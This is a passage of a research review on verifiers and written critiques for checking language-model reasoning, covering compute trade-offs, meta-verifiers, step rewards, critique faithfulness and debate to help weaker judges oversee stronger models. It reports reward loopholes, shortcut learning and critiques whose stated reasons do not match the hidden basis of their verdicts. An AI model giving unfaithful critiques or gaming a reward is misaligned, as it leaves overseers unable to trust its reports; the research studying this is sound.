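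The results do support one argument for critiques, that they matter most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained Llama verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, which would raise a 40% success rate to 52%. The near-doubling on AIME, a much harder test than the verifier's training problems, also supports this. Voting fails when the correct answer isn't the most common one, which happens often on hard problems.

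Better critiques also reduce the compute needed. The trained Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less than the same model with only a prompt. In most cases the team needed at least 32 critiques per solution for good results, which suggests that single critiques were noisy, and a more reliable verifier could use fewer.

Singhi and colleagues estimated how developers with a large compute budget should divide it between solutions and critiques. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With 16 times the budget, the best split has about five times as many solutions and three times as many critiques of each. For the other two models they tested, the best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of critiques per solution.

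### Critiques against a small scorer

Voting takes no compute beyond generating the solutions, but it ignores their content. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar scorer with 1.5 billion parameters as an intermediate option and compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion. Heimdall was built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same reasoning model that wrote the solutions.

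On three of the four test sets, choosing a solution by the scorer's rating alone was less accurate than taking a vote without a verifier. With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, the vote was right 66.6% of the time, and the solution the scorer rated highest was right 60.8% of the time. The more solutions there are, the more likely it is that a wrong one gets a very high score.

The scorer became useful when the team combined it with the vote. A weighted vote reached 68.8%. A second method, which reached 69.1%, gives each answer the value

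mean score − α ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of solutions with that answer, N is the total and α is 0.5. Suppose 15 of 32 solutions agree on an answer and have a mean score of 0.6, while a single solution with a different answer scores 0.95. The penalties are 0.11 and 0.87, so the common answer wins by 0.49 to 0.08. Heimdall's scores went through the same formula, so both verifiers had the benefit of the vote.

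Their costs were far apart. For 32 solutions to one AIME problem:

| Task | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Scoring them with the small scorer | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 s |
| Writing two Heimdall critiques of each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

Even one critique per solution takes Heimdall about 76 times as many operations as the scorer. Much of the difference comes from Heimdall having about 21 times as many parameters, and with a scorer of the same size the ratio would be closer to 4. A critique also takes about 2,000 times as long, and that gap is harder to reduce because a model has to write it one token at a time.

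The small scorer combined with the vote gave better answers up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, per problem. Above that, Heimdall did better, with two critiques per solution. By the team's timings, 22.5 minutes is enough for about 30 scored solutions or about seven that Heimdall has checked twice. That is too long to wait for a chatbot to answer a homework question, but reasonable for a result that a company or a mathematician will rely on.

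The scorer's 15.3-point lead in the paper's abstract applies to a budget of 13.8 minutes, which is the time it takes to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice. The critiques cannot change the answer when there is only one solution, while the scoring method has time for 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can choose among four solutions, the lead is 2.8 points. When the budget is measured in operations instead of time, the lead is 6.1 points at the equivalent of about 8 solutions and 2.5 points at about 16. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem.

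Both studies tested verdicts on whole solutions. Step verifiers could be more accurate, but some also use more compute. R-PRM averages ten analyses of every step, so a ten-step solution needs a hundred.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to the critic

Developers can combine different kinds of verifier. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that generative verifiers typically choose better than scalar ones built on the same model, but are usually slower. For systems that handle many requests, it suggests cascades, in which a scorer that needs little compute checks every solution and only the doubtful ones go to the critic.

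By Montgomery's figures, scoring 32 solutions adds 2% to the compute used to write them, and critiquing each one once with Heimdall adds another 155%. If the scorer passes only four solutions to Heimdall, the critiques add 19% instead. When 30 of the 32 solutions reach the same answer, the developer might skip the critic altogether.

A cascade's saving depends on the scorer having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. The scalar scorer in the GenRM study gave 0.999 to the faulty streaming solution, so a cascade would not have sent that solution to the critic, which caught the error. Also sending the critic a random sample of the high-confidence cases would at least show how often the scorer is confidently wrong.

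### Comparing solutions side by side

Another way to get more from each critique is to have it cover several solutions. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) propose GenSelect, in which a reasoning model reads summaries of up to 16 solutions, compares them in writing and picks the best. To choose among 64 solutions, the model compares four groups of 16 and then compares the four winners. This takes five written comparisons, while critiquing each solution separately takes at least 64 critiques.

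The team tested this at roughly equal cost on 256 competition problems. One side spent its whole budget on 2N solutions and took a vote. The other wrote N solutions and N comparisons (per cent correct):

| Model | N | Vote among 2N solutions | N solutions and N comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
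| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0 | 71.9 |

This is the best equal-compute result for written checking, with only 8 to 32 texts per problem. The same model, QwQ-32B, needed 4 times the compute to match voting when it critiqued solutions one at a time in Singhi and colleagues' tests. The tests differ, but Toshniwal's results show a similar contrast. With 64 solutions from QwQ-32B, separate critiques beat voting by 0.7 points (69.1% against 68.4%), while a single round of GenSelect beat it by 3.7 points.

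A likely reason is that comparing solutions helps the model locate errors. If two solutions give different answers, at least one contains an error, and the model can look for the point where they diverge, which it can't do with a single solution. The equal-cost claim is approximate, because the team counted texts rather than tokens and each comparison requires reading many summaries. The comparisons also can't start until the solutions are finished, so getting an answer probably takes longer than with voting. GenSelect explains why it prefers one solution but doesn't give a verdict on every step.

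### Proofs, where there is no answer to count

Voting (self-consistency) works only when solutions end in a short answer that a program can compare. Two proofs of the same theorem end with the same statement whether or not they are valid, so voting can't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones. A developer can still use a scalar scorer or a critic.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, run several checks of a proof and reject it if any of them reports an error. (Montgomery's team uses "pessimistic verification" for the formula that penalizes rare answers.) The rule suits a verifier that often misses errors but seldom reports false ones. Suppose one check finds a real error 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a correct proof 2% of the time. If eight checks are independent, at least one finds the error with probability 1 − 0.7⁸,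 or 94%, and a correct proof passes all eight with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. A majority vote, which needs five rejections, would catch the error only 6% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors.

The rule works well only if the verifier rarely rejects correct proofs. If each check independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm, only 43% of correct proofs pass eight checks. Huang and colleagues read through rejections of proofs that human graders had marked correct. They judged 2 of 20 rejections by GPT-5 to be nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

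Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a check reports an error. An obvious mistake takes one check to catch, and only proofs that keep passing are read closely. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's F1 on 1,000 graded Olympiad proofs rose from 76.8% to 83.3%. It caught about 82% of the flawed proofs, up from 66%, but passed 85% of the correct ones, down from 92%. This did better than a single check with longer reasoning that used the same number of tokens.

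The team also used the method to solve problems, with the solver revising its proof each time the verifier rejected it. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points without a verifier, using about 129,000 tokens. With repeated checks of the whole proof, it scored 17 using 1.3 million tokens. With the halving method, it scored 22 using just under a million, nearly eight times as many as without a verifier. It is unclear whether this was the best use of the tokens, because part of the gain may come from the revisions and the team did not test a scalar scorer. But some systems already check each proof 64 times, and the halving method scored higher than plain repetition with fewer tokens.

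### Step scores with no text at all

The work on scorers and votes concerns choosing among finished solutions. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, late 2026) tests whether a verifier needs to write when it scores single steps during training. Its system, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that takes a yes-or-no question and returns a probability, without giving it step labels or further training. After each attempt at a task, DM-PRM sends Jev a log of the attempt and asks, for every step, whether that step made progress.

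The solver was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learning to act in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld it does household chores described in text, and in WebShop it has to buy a product that fits an instruction. The basic training method, GRPO, gives all the steps of an attempt the same credit, according to whether the attempt succeeded. DM-PRM adds a separate credit for each step,

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

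where p is the probability for the step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts at the same task. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.2, a step with p = 0.75 gets a credit of 3 and one with p = 0.05 gets −0.5. This helps most at the start, when all attempts at a task often fail and the outcome gives the solver almost nothing to learn from.

The final success rates were as follows (per cent):

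| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |

Training depended on which actions the scores rewarded. When the team replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave credit for any valid action that had a new effect, training went worse than with no step credit. The solver learned to look around and examine things instead of doing the chore.

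DM-PRM is also cheap. Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run. On samples from ProcessBench and three other error-finding tests, the decision model cost between $0.06 and $0.73 per thousand items and took about 0.3 seconds to respond. Claude Sonnet 5, prompted to name the first wrong step, cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per thousand and took 7 to 10 seconds. Fan and colleagues don't report accuracy on these tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether a written judge is worth the extra money.

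These results are strong evidence that a step verifier can be useful without writing anything. A critique might still add something, because the team never trained a solver on the scores of a judge that reasons first. The ScalePRM paper made that comparison for mathematics, and the solver learned more from the verifier that wrote its reasons.

The tasks probably explain much of DM-PRM's success. The decision model can read in the log whether the solver picked up the right cup or clicked on something that wasn't there, and the last line records how the attempt ended. Judging such a step takes little inference. Fan and colleagues also did some of the reasoning in advance by writing into the question what counts as progress in each setting, such as opening a place that the solver has not yet searched. A step in an Olympiad proof may need several inferences that nobody can write down beforehand,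 and GenPRM's 15-point gain from a single written critique was on mathematical steps.

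## Does the critique name errors that exist?

A verifier can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. Suppose a solver has to find the area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 20 and whose length is 2 more than its width. It writes four steps:

1. Let the width be w, so the length is w + 2.
2. The perimeter gives 2(w + w + 2) = 20, or 4w + 4 = 20.
3. So w = 4.
4. The length is 6, and the area is 4 × 6 = 28.

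The only error is in step 4, since 4 × 6 is 24. A verifier rejects the solution, but its critique faults step 2 for counting the length twice. Counting it once would give 2w + (w + 2) = 20. The verdict is right, but so is step 2, because a rectangle has two long sides. A student who trusted the critique would replace a correct equation and get w = 6 and an area of 48.

### Three separate properties

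A right verdict can come with a critique that is not sound, because its claimed errors don't exist, or not faithful, because the verdict doesn't depend on its reasons. The rectangle solution shows how these properties come apart:

| What the verifier writes | What its verdict depends on | Verdict | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 is 24, so step 4 is wrong | the multiplication | right | yes | yes |
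| Step 2 should count the length once | its mistaken view of step 2 | right | no | yes |
| 4 × 6 is 24, so step 4 is wrong | a memory that the answer is 24 | right | yes | no |
| Step 2 should count the length once | a memory that the answer is 24 | right | no | no |
| Every step is correct | its failure to notice the error | wrong | yes | yes |

The bottom row is sound only in a technical sense, because a critique that claims no errors can't claim a false one.

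A sound critique is useful even if it is unfaithful, because anyone can check a claim such as 4 × 6 = 24. But an unfaithful critique misleads the reader about how the verifier works. A verifier that relies on remembered answers will do worse on a new problem, and the reader can't tell this from its critique. If a critique is faithful but unsound, the reader can see the mistaken reason and overrule the verdict.

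Asking the verifier for the number of the first wrong step would show that the complaint about step 2 is wrong, but it would not catch a critique that correctly names step 4 and gives a false reason, such as "the area is half the product of the sides".

### Why training usually rewards only the verdict

Developers can automatically compare a verdict with a label, but they rarely have labels for the reasons a critique gives. So most of the methods so far keep or reward a critique when its verdict matches the label, regardless of how it describes the error.

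Reinforcement learning then credits the whole text of a critique. Suppose a verifier writes eight critiques of the rectangle solution. Two identify the real error, four reject the solution because of a false claim about step 2, and two approve it. If a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.75. Each of the six rejections scores 0.25 above the average, so training makes every word in them more likely, including the false claim. That claim gets twice as much total reinforcement as the correct diagnosis because it appears in four critiques rather than two.

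Rewarding critiques for giving the correct step number would fix this example, since the four critiques would earn nothing. But a critique that identified the right step for the wrong reason would still earn the full reward.

### A second model that checks the critique

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a reward that also depends on the critique's content. Their verifier describes any problems it finds in a mathematical proof and gives the whole proof one score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or critical gap. For training data, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs.

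The first version of the reward was

R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it does not. For a proof with a fatal error, s is 0. If the verifier also gives it 0, the reward is 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, even if the error it describes does not exist.

To remove this loophole, the team trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and rates the critique. The rating multiplies the reward:

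R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

If the meta-verifier follows its instructions perfectly, critiques of a fatally flawed proof earn the following:

| Critique | Verifier's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real error but treats it as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
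| Finds no error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To create training data for the meta-verifier, mathematicians rated critiques written by the first verifier. They checked whether the proof contained what the critique attributed to it, whether each claimed error existed, and whether the critique explained it accurately. A critique got 0 if all its claimed errors were false and 0.5 if only some were. It also got 0.5 if the errors were real but the wording was inaccurate or the score did not fit them. Reinforcement learning then trained the meta-verifier to write an analysis of a critique and end with a rating close to the mathematicians' rating.

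Nothing checks the meta-verifier's own analysis, so it could give the right rating for the wrong reason. An unchecked analysis matters less here than it does for the verifier, because only the meta-verifier's rating enters the verifier's reward. The design also relies on the main premise of the oversight view, that checking a claimed error is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues report that language models, too, need fewer examples to learn to check errors than to learn to find them.

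### What the improvement from 0.85 to 0.96 means

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before.

However, the meta-verifier used in training also produced this measurement. Training against a rating should raise that rating, and if the meta-verifier tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the verifier may have learned to make more such claims. Mathematicians could settle the question by rating critiques from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The team used the two models to label new proofs automatically and reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. That supports the system as a whole but does not directly test the critiques.

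The rating also doesn't penalize missed errors. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a critique that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. A verifier could therefore raise its average rating by naming fewer errors. The unchanged accuracy of its scores limits how much of the higher rating this can explain, because the verifier still had to give bad proofs low scores and name errors that justified them.

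The limit is weaker for proofs with minor errors. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5, and the verifier suspects a minor error but isn't sure. Under the old reward, naming the error and scoring the proof 0.5 earned 1 whether or not the error existed. Under the new reward, the same response earns 1 if the error is real and 0 if it isn't, while approving the proof earns 0.5 either way. Naming the error is therefore better only if it is more than 50% likely to be real. This reduces false alarms but may teach the verifier to leave out real errors it is unsure about, which readers then can't check.

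The result also bears on the accuracy view. If verdicts depended heavily on the written reasons, one might expect sounder reasons to produce better verdicts, but here they did not. Perhaps the first verifier could already identify the bad proofs and was poor only at explaining why they were bad.

### Can outcome labels teach a verifier to check steps?

A meta-verifier needs expert ratings. Two studies seem to conflict on whether outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer is right, are enough to produce good step checking without such ratings.

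*Process Reward Models That Think* compares two ways of filtering training critiques. One kept a critique only if every step verdict matched the human label, which left 65,000. The other required only that the last verdict match the correctness of the final answer, which left 128,000. The team trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the two verifiers to guide a solver in beam search. The solver did substantially worse with the verifier trained on the larger set.

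Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to judge steps well without giving it step labels. Their method, TIPS, has the model reason in writing, label every step itself and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no direct reward for its step labels. Training used only 3,200 solutions.

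TIPS raised F1 on ProcessBench from 63.8% to 77.7% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 60.3% to 85.2% for the version of the model built for long reasoning. The long-reasoning version scored higher than every other trained verifier in the paper's comparison, including a 72-billion-parameter scalar scorer (78.3%), but lower than o1-mini. ThinkPRM-14B scores 59.1% on this standard measure. Some of TIPS's larger gain may come from the model learning to finish its critiques, as much of ThinkPRM's gain did.

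Two control experiments help explain the gains. When the team removed the written reasoning and had the model output only labels, the same training raised F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. When they trained the model to solve problems instead of check solutions, it solved slightly more problems on one competition set and fewer on another, and its ProcessBench score fell by a point. The improvement therefore depended on reasoning about a given solution, not on better problem-solving.

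### What the theory behind TIPS guarantees

The paper also gives a mathematical argument. Let D be the outcome label, Y the correct step labels, R the model's internal representation after reading the solution, and Z the text it then writes. H stands for entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and I(Z; Y | R) is the information that the text contains about the step labels beyond what is already in R. If the model predicts the outcome wrongly with probability Pₑ, then

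I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R),

where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before the model writes. The next one subtracts for prediction errors, and the last subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew which steps were right. In mathematics this last term is usually small, since a solution with no wrong steps reaches the right answer.

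If both outcomes are equally likely before the critique is written, the model predicts the outcome with 90% accuracy afterwards, and the last term is zero, then the text must contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the steps. The bound cannot exceed 1 bit, because the outcome has only two values. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution takes about 3.5 bits if all eleven possibilities (ten steps or no error) are equally likely. A text that read only "this solution is wrong" or invented a fault in step 2 could satisfy the bound. The argument explains why the text has to reflect something about the steps, but it does not imply the good localisation found experimentally on ProcessBench.

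### Both findings can be right

Lucky guesses affect filtering and reinforcement learning differently. Suppose half of a model's critiques are careless and reach the right verdict 50% of the time, and the other half are careful and reach it 90% of the time. A filter that checks only the verdict keeps 50% of the careless critiques and 90% of the careful ones, so 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of the training examples are careless. The verifier then learns to imitate that mixture.

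Reinforcement learning repeats the selection on the model's new critiques. If each round shifted the proportions in the same way, the share of careless critiques would fall to about 5% after five rounds. TIPS can therefore remove guessing that one round of filtering leaves in the data.

Repetition doesn't remove every bad critique. A verifier might solve the problem itself, find that the final answer is wrong, and name whichever step looks suspicious as the error. It would predict outcomes as well as a careful checker does, so both would earn the same reward.

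Something like this seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions improved quickly during TIPS training, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model found a shortcut to predicting the outcome. They recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the responses start getting shorter. Checking for this requires no step labels.

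TIPS also transferred less well to tasks where the outcome depends less closely on the steps taken. When a model searches for information or uses tools, it can fail because of something it didn't do, so there may be no wrong step to find. Across four such test sets, TIPS raised the rate of finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, and one model got worse on one of the sets.

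The two studies also made different comparisons. The filtering test compared two kinds of labels and found step labels better for guiding a solver. The TIPS experiments compared models before and after outcome training, but did not test the same model trained with rewards for its step verdicts. Outcome labels can therefore work well even if step labels would work better.

### What people found when they read the explanations

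None of these scores measures soundness. The filtering test measured the solver's accuracy, and ProcessBench scores only the step number, not the explanation. The ThinkPRM paper acknowledges that spurious critiques may remain even in the data filtered by step labels.

The TIPS team had two annotators with doctoral-level training examine 60 critiques by the smaller-scoring model, 15 from each part of ProcessBench. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those. About one in five correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation, though with a sample this small, the true share could easily be 10% or 30%.

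This directly measures the gap between getting a step verdict right and writing a sound critique. It doesn't show whether outcome training widened or narrowed that gap, because the annotators did not grade the model's explanations from before training. They also did not grade explanations from the model that scored 85.2%.

### Rewarding the points that people raise

*EnGRICH* starts from a list of points that a good critique should make, instead of rating a finished critique directly. It trains a reward model to compare two responses to a request, so its results concern preferences, which involve taste, and not wrong steps in a solution.

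Of the 60,000 pairs in its training data, 12,000 came with critiques by people. A large language model turned these into short lists of key points, such as a miscalculated product in one response. A second model learned to write similar lists from the request and the two responses alone, so that it could supply them for the other 48,000 pairs. A checking model then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is

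F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

The reward is 0 when the model prefers the wrong response and 1 + λ × F1 when it prefers the right one, where λ sets the size of the bonus. A poor critique can still get a reward of 1 if its verdict is right. But when every critique in a group prefers the right response, rewarding only the verdict would give them all the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. The bonus gives the better critiques a higher reward.

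A critique can include an invented fault without lowering its F1 if the fault contradicts none of the listed points, because the checking model assesses the critique only on those points. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier would penalise the invented fault, but it does not penalise omissions, whereas EnGRICH does. A reward that used both checks would cover more of what a reader needs from a critique.

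The team had GPT-5.5 compare the critiques with human ones. A critique counted as unreliable if it shared no more than half of its core arguments with the human one. For a 12-billion-parameter model, 25.8% of right verdicts came with an unreliable critique when it was trained without the bonus, and 17.1% when it was trained with it. This is better evidence than DeepSeekMath-V2's rating because the judge was not involved in the training. However, a critique that made different but true points would also count as unreliable.

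The bonus also raised the average accuracy of the verdicts over seven test sets by about 2 points, whereas the accuracy of DeepSeekMath-V2's scores did not change, possibly because a choice between two responses is easy to guess, so information about the reasons helps more there. In other tests, language models improved their answers more when they revised them using these critiques than when they used critiques from differently trained reward models.

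### Errors a model detects but does not write down

Better rewards for the critique do not make it faithful, because a model could reach its verdict in some other way and then learn to find a real error to go with it. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the written reasoning and see whether the verdict changes too.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with models that reason in writing before giving a final answer. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the mistake carried through the reasoning to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct.

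Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right final answer while their written reasoning stayed wrong in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems and 41% to 59% of harder ones. They explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of the grade-school problems. Qwen3-4B corrected it in writing much more often, in 43% of the grade-school problems and 82% of the harder ones, but still reached the right answer without a written correction in 20% and 11%, respectively.

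The team checked whether the models had memorised the answers by testing them on new problems that were not public, and found the same pattern. The pattern also persisted when the team hid the question, so that the models had to work from the corrupted reasoning. The models therefore probably didn't just start again from the question. They could still have recomputed the sum, since reasoning that contains "3 + 4 = 6" also contains the 3 and the 4. Either way, the final answer did not depend on the written conclusion in the way a reader would assume.

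Such recoveries were rare when the models made their own mistakes. They occurred in under 2% of ordinary runs, though that figure includes the many runs with no mistake. Among the grade-school runs with wrong reasoning, between 5% and 11% ended in a right answer. A model presumably detects a slip it wouldn't make itself more easily than a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding. A verifier checking another model's solution may encounter both kinds.

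### Steering the model towards finding errors

To look for a trace of this ability inside the models, Phan and colleagues compared their internal activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. For 1,000 problems, they took the average activations during a correct final answer that followed corrupted reasoning and subtracted those during a correct answer that followed sound reasoning. The average difference over all problems is a direction v. They could then steer the model by changing its activations h to

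h + αv,

where a positive α pushes it in that direction and a negative α pushes it away. When they translated v into the words it makes most likely, the top results included "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and "however".

When α was set to 1, the share of flawed ProcessBench solutions in which the models found the error rose by about 5 points. Negative values lowered it. In one example, R1-32B checked a calculation that reduced to 7 + 2 + 20, which the problem gave as 30. Without steering, the model went over the sum twice and accepted 30 both times. With steering, it paused after 7 + 2 = 9, added 20 and got 29.

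The experiment suggests that the models' ordinary written checking did not use all of their ability to detect errors. But steering may also have lowered their threshold for objecting. Qwen3-4B, for example, approved somewhat fewer correct solutions when steered. F1 still tended to rise with α, so the extra errors found generally outweighed the false alarms. The steering direction also comes from corrupted arithmetic, and may capture how a model responds to a contradiction in its text more than a general ability to criticise.

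Hidden detection is mostly good on the accuracy view, because a model can give the right answer after writing something false. It is a problem for oversight because a critique may approve a step that the model has internally detected as wrong, as Saunders and colleagues suspected when their models' ratings outperformed their written critiques. A critique may also reject a solution for an invented fault when the verdict depends on an error it never mentions. In the rectangle example, showing the verifier that step 2 is correct would then not change its verdict.

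Except for the steering tests, which involved checking someone else's solution, these experiments tested models solving problems. A trained verifier could be tested the same way, by inserting a false statement into its critique, such as "4 × 6 is 28, so step 4 is correct", and seeing whether it still rejects the solution. A verifier built for accuracy should ignore the false statement. But if it ignores the statement without correcting it in writing, a person reading the critique can't tell why the verifier reached its verdict.

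## Do critiques help a judge weaker than the solver?

The oversight view depends on critiques improving the decisions of a judge who could not have checked the solution alone. Critiques matter most when the judge would miss an error without help but can evaluate a critique that points it out. If the judge would have found the error anyway, the critique only saves time, and if the judge can't evaluate the critique, the critic is effectively making the decision.

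### What a weak judge can check

Suppose the judge of the rectangle solution has forgotten how to set up equations but can still multiply. This judge can confirm the critic's complaint that step 4 is wrong because 4 × 6 is 24. The judge can also dismiss the false complaint about step 2 by drawing a rectangle and adding up its four sides. But if the critic reports no error, the judge has no claim to check.

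To put this in numbers, suppose the critic misses a share m of flawed solutions and objects to a share f of correct ones. The judge finds no errors alone, confirms a real error with probability u and dismisses a false one with probability d. The judge then makes two kinds of mistake:

flawed solutions passed = m + (1 − m)(1 − u)

correct solutions rejected = f(1 − d)

If m = 0.3, f = 0.1, u = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the judge passes 37% of flawed solutions and rejects 2% of correct ones. Checking the critiques perfectly would eliminate the false rejections, but the judge would still pass the 30% of flawed solutions whose errors the critiques missed.

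### Critiques that come with a witness

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to build a test of mathematical ability, intended to compare models on problems so hard that nobody has a trustworthy answer key. In this test, a critique is a claim together with a witness, which proves the error and which a judge can check by reading only a short excerpt of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample to a lemma or an algebra mistake in a particular line.

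A verifier V with a limited budget of effort B examines the witness w for a question q and answer a:

Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved.

A critique is valid only if the verifier upholds it, and an answer counts as correct if no critic produces a valid critique of it. The scheme assumes that verifiers never uphold a mistaken critique. Under that assumption, a valid critique proves the answer wrong, but an answer with no valid critique may still contain an error that the critics missed.

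The rules also require the critic to give the right reason. If a critic calls a proof circular when the real problem is a missing case, the judge rejects the critique and the flawed answer stands. A critique that identifies one real error and invents another still succeeds, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier would mark it down. Critics may also object that nobody can check an answer within the budget because it skips a crucial step or leaves a symbol undefined. This makes it harder for a solver to hide a weak step by leaving it out.

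Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's. The model that wrote each question then critiqued the answers to it. Critics accepted 1,201 of 1,819 answers and alleged errors in the other 618. Panels of uninvolved models unanimously upheld 92% of these allegations, and people judged the 44 allegations on which the panels disagreed. The resulting ranking of solvers correlated with their scores on three mathematics competitions at 0.82 to 0.85, though a correlation across eight models is imprecise.

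Marro and colleagues tested whether a weak judge could replace people by having each model decide the disputed claims. Even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mostly agreed with the people, and the rankings hardly changed. The stable rankings are weak evidence, because people decided only 61 claims in the main experiment, while the rankings are based on 1,897 results. The agreement is stronger evidence, but the judges also read a debate in which the solver could concede the error, which would make some decisions easy.

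The study also gives a rough measure of missed errors. If two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, the critics must have missed an error in at least one. Contradictions occurred in 4.2% of pairs overall, in 14% to 18% of pairs that included GPT-3.5, and in less than 0.5% of pairs of the strongest models. The true rate of missed errors could be higher, since two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

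### Five weak judges, with and without a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) directly tested whether critiques help a weaker judge by comparing the same judge with and without a critique. It used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Programs were checked with tests, and puzzle answers were checked against a hidden grid. One model solved each problem and, in a separate role, criticised the answer. A weaker model from the same family judged the answer.

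The judges worked in four formats: the answer alone, the answer with the solver's defence, the answer with the critic's opening statement, and a full debate with two rounds of speeches from both sides. The critic was free to agree with the solver, so neither had to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

The score is macro-F1, the average of one F1 for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table gives the gain from adding the critique to the answer alone, and the gain from a full debate over the solver's defence, both in points of macro-F1:

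| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve | Gain from the critique | Gain from the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65% | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 13% | 17.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 29% | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 59% | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 52% | 2.3 | −0.2 |

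The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant and those in the bottom two are not. The Gemini result is the closest to the evidence required to support the oversight view, because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight and still made far better decisions with a critique. The Qwen3.5-122B gains are probably overstated, because instructions to distrust the solver made the judge worse at judging without a critic. With simpler instructions, the gains were 10.1 and 7.3 points.

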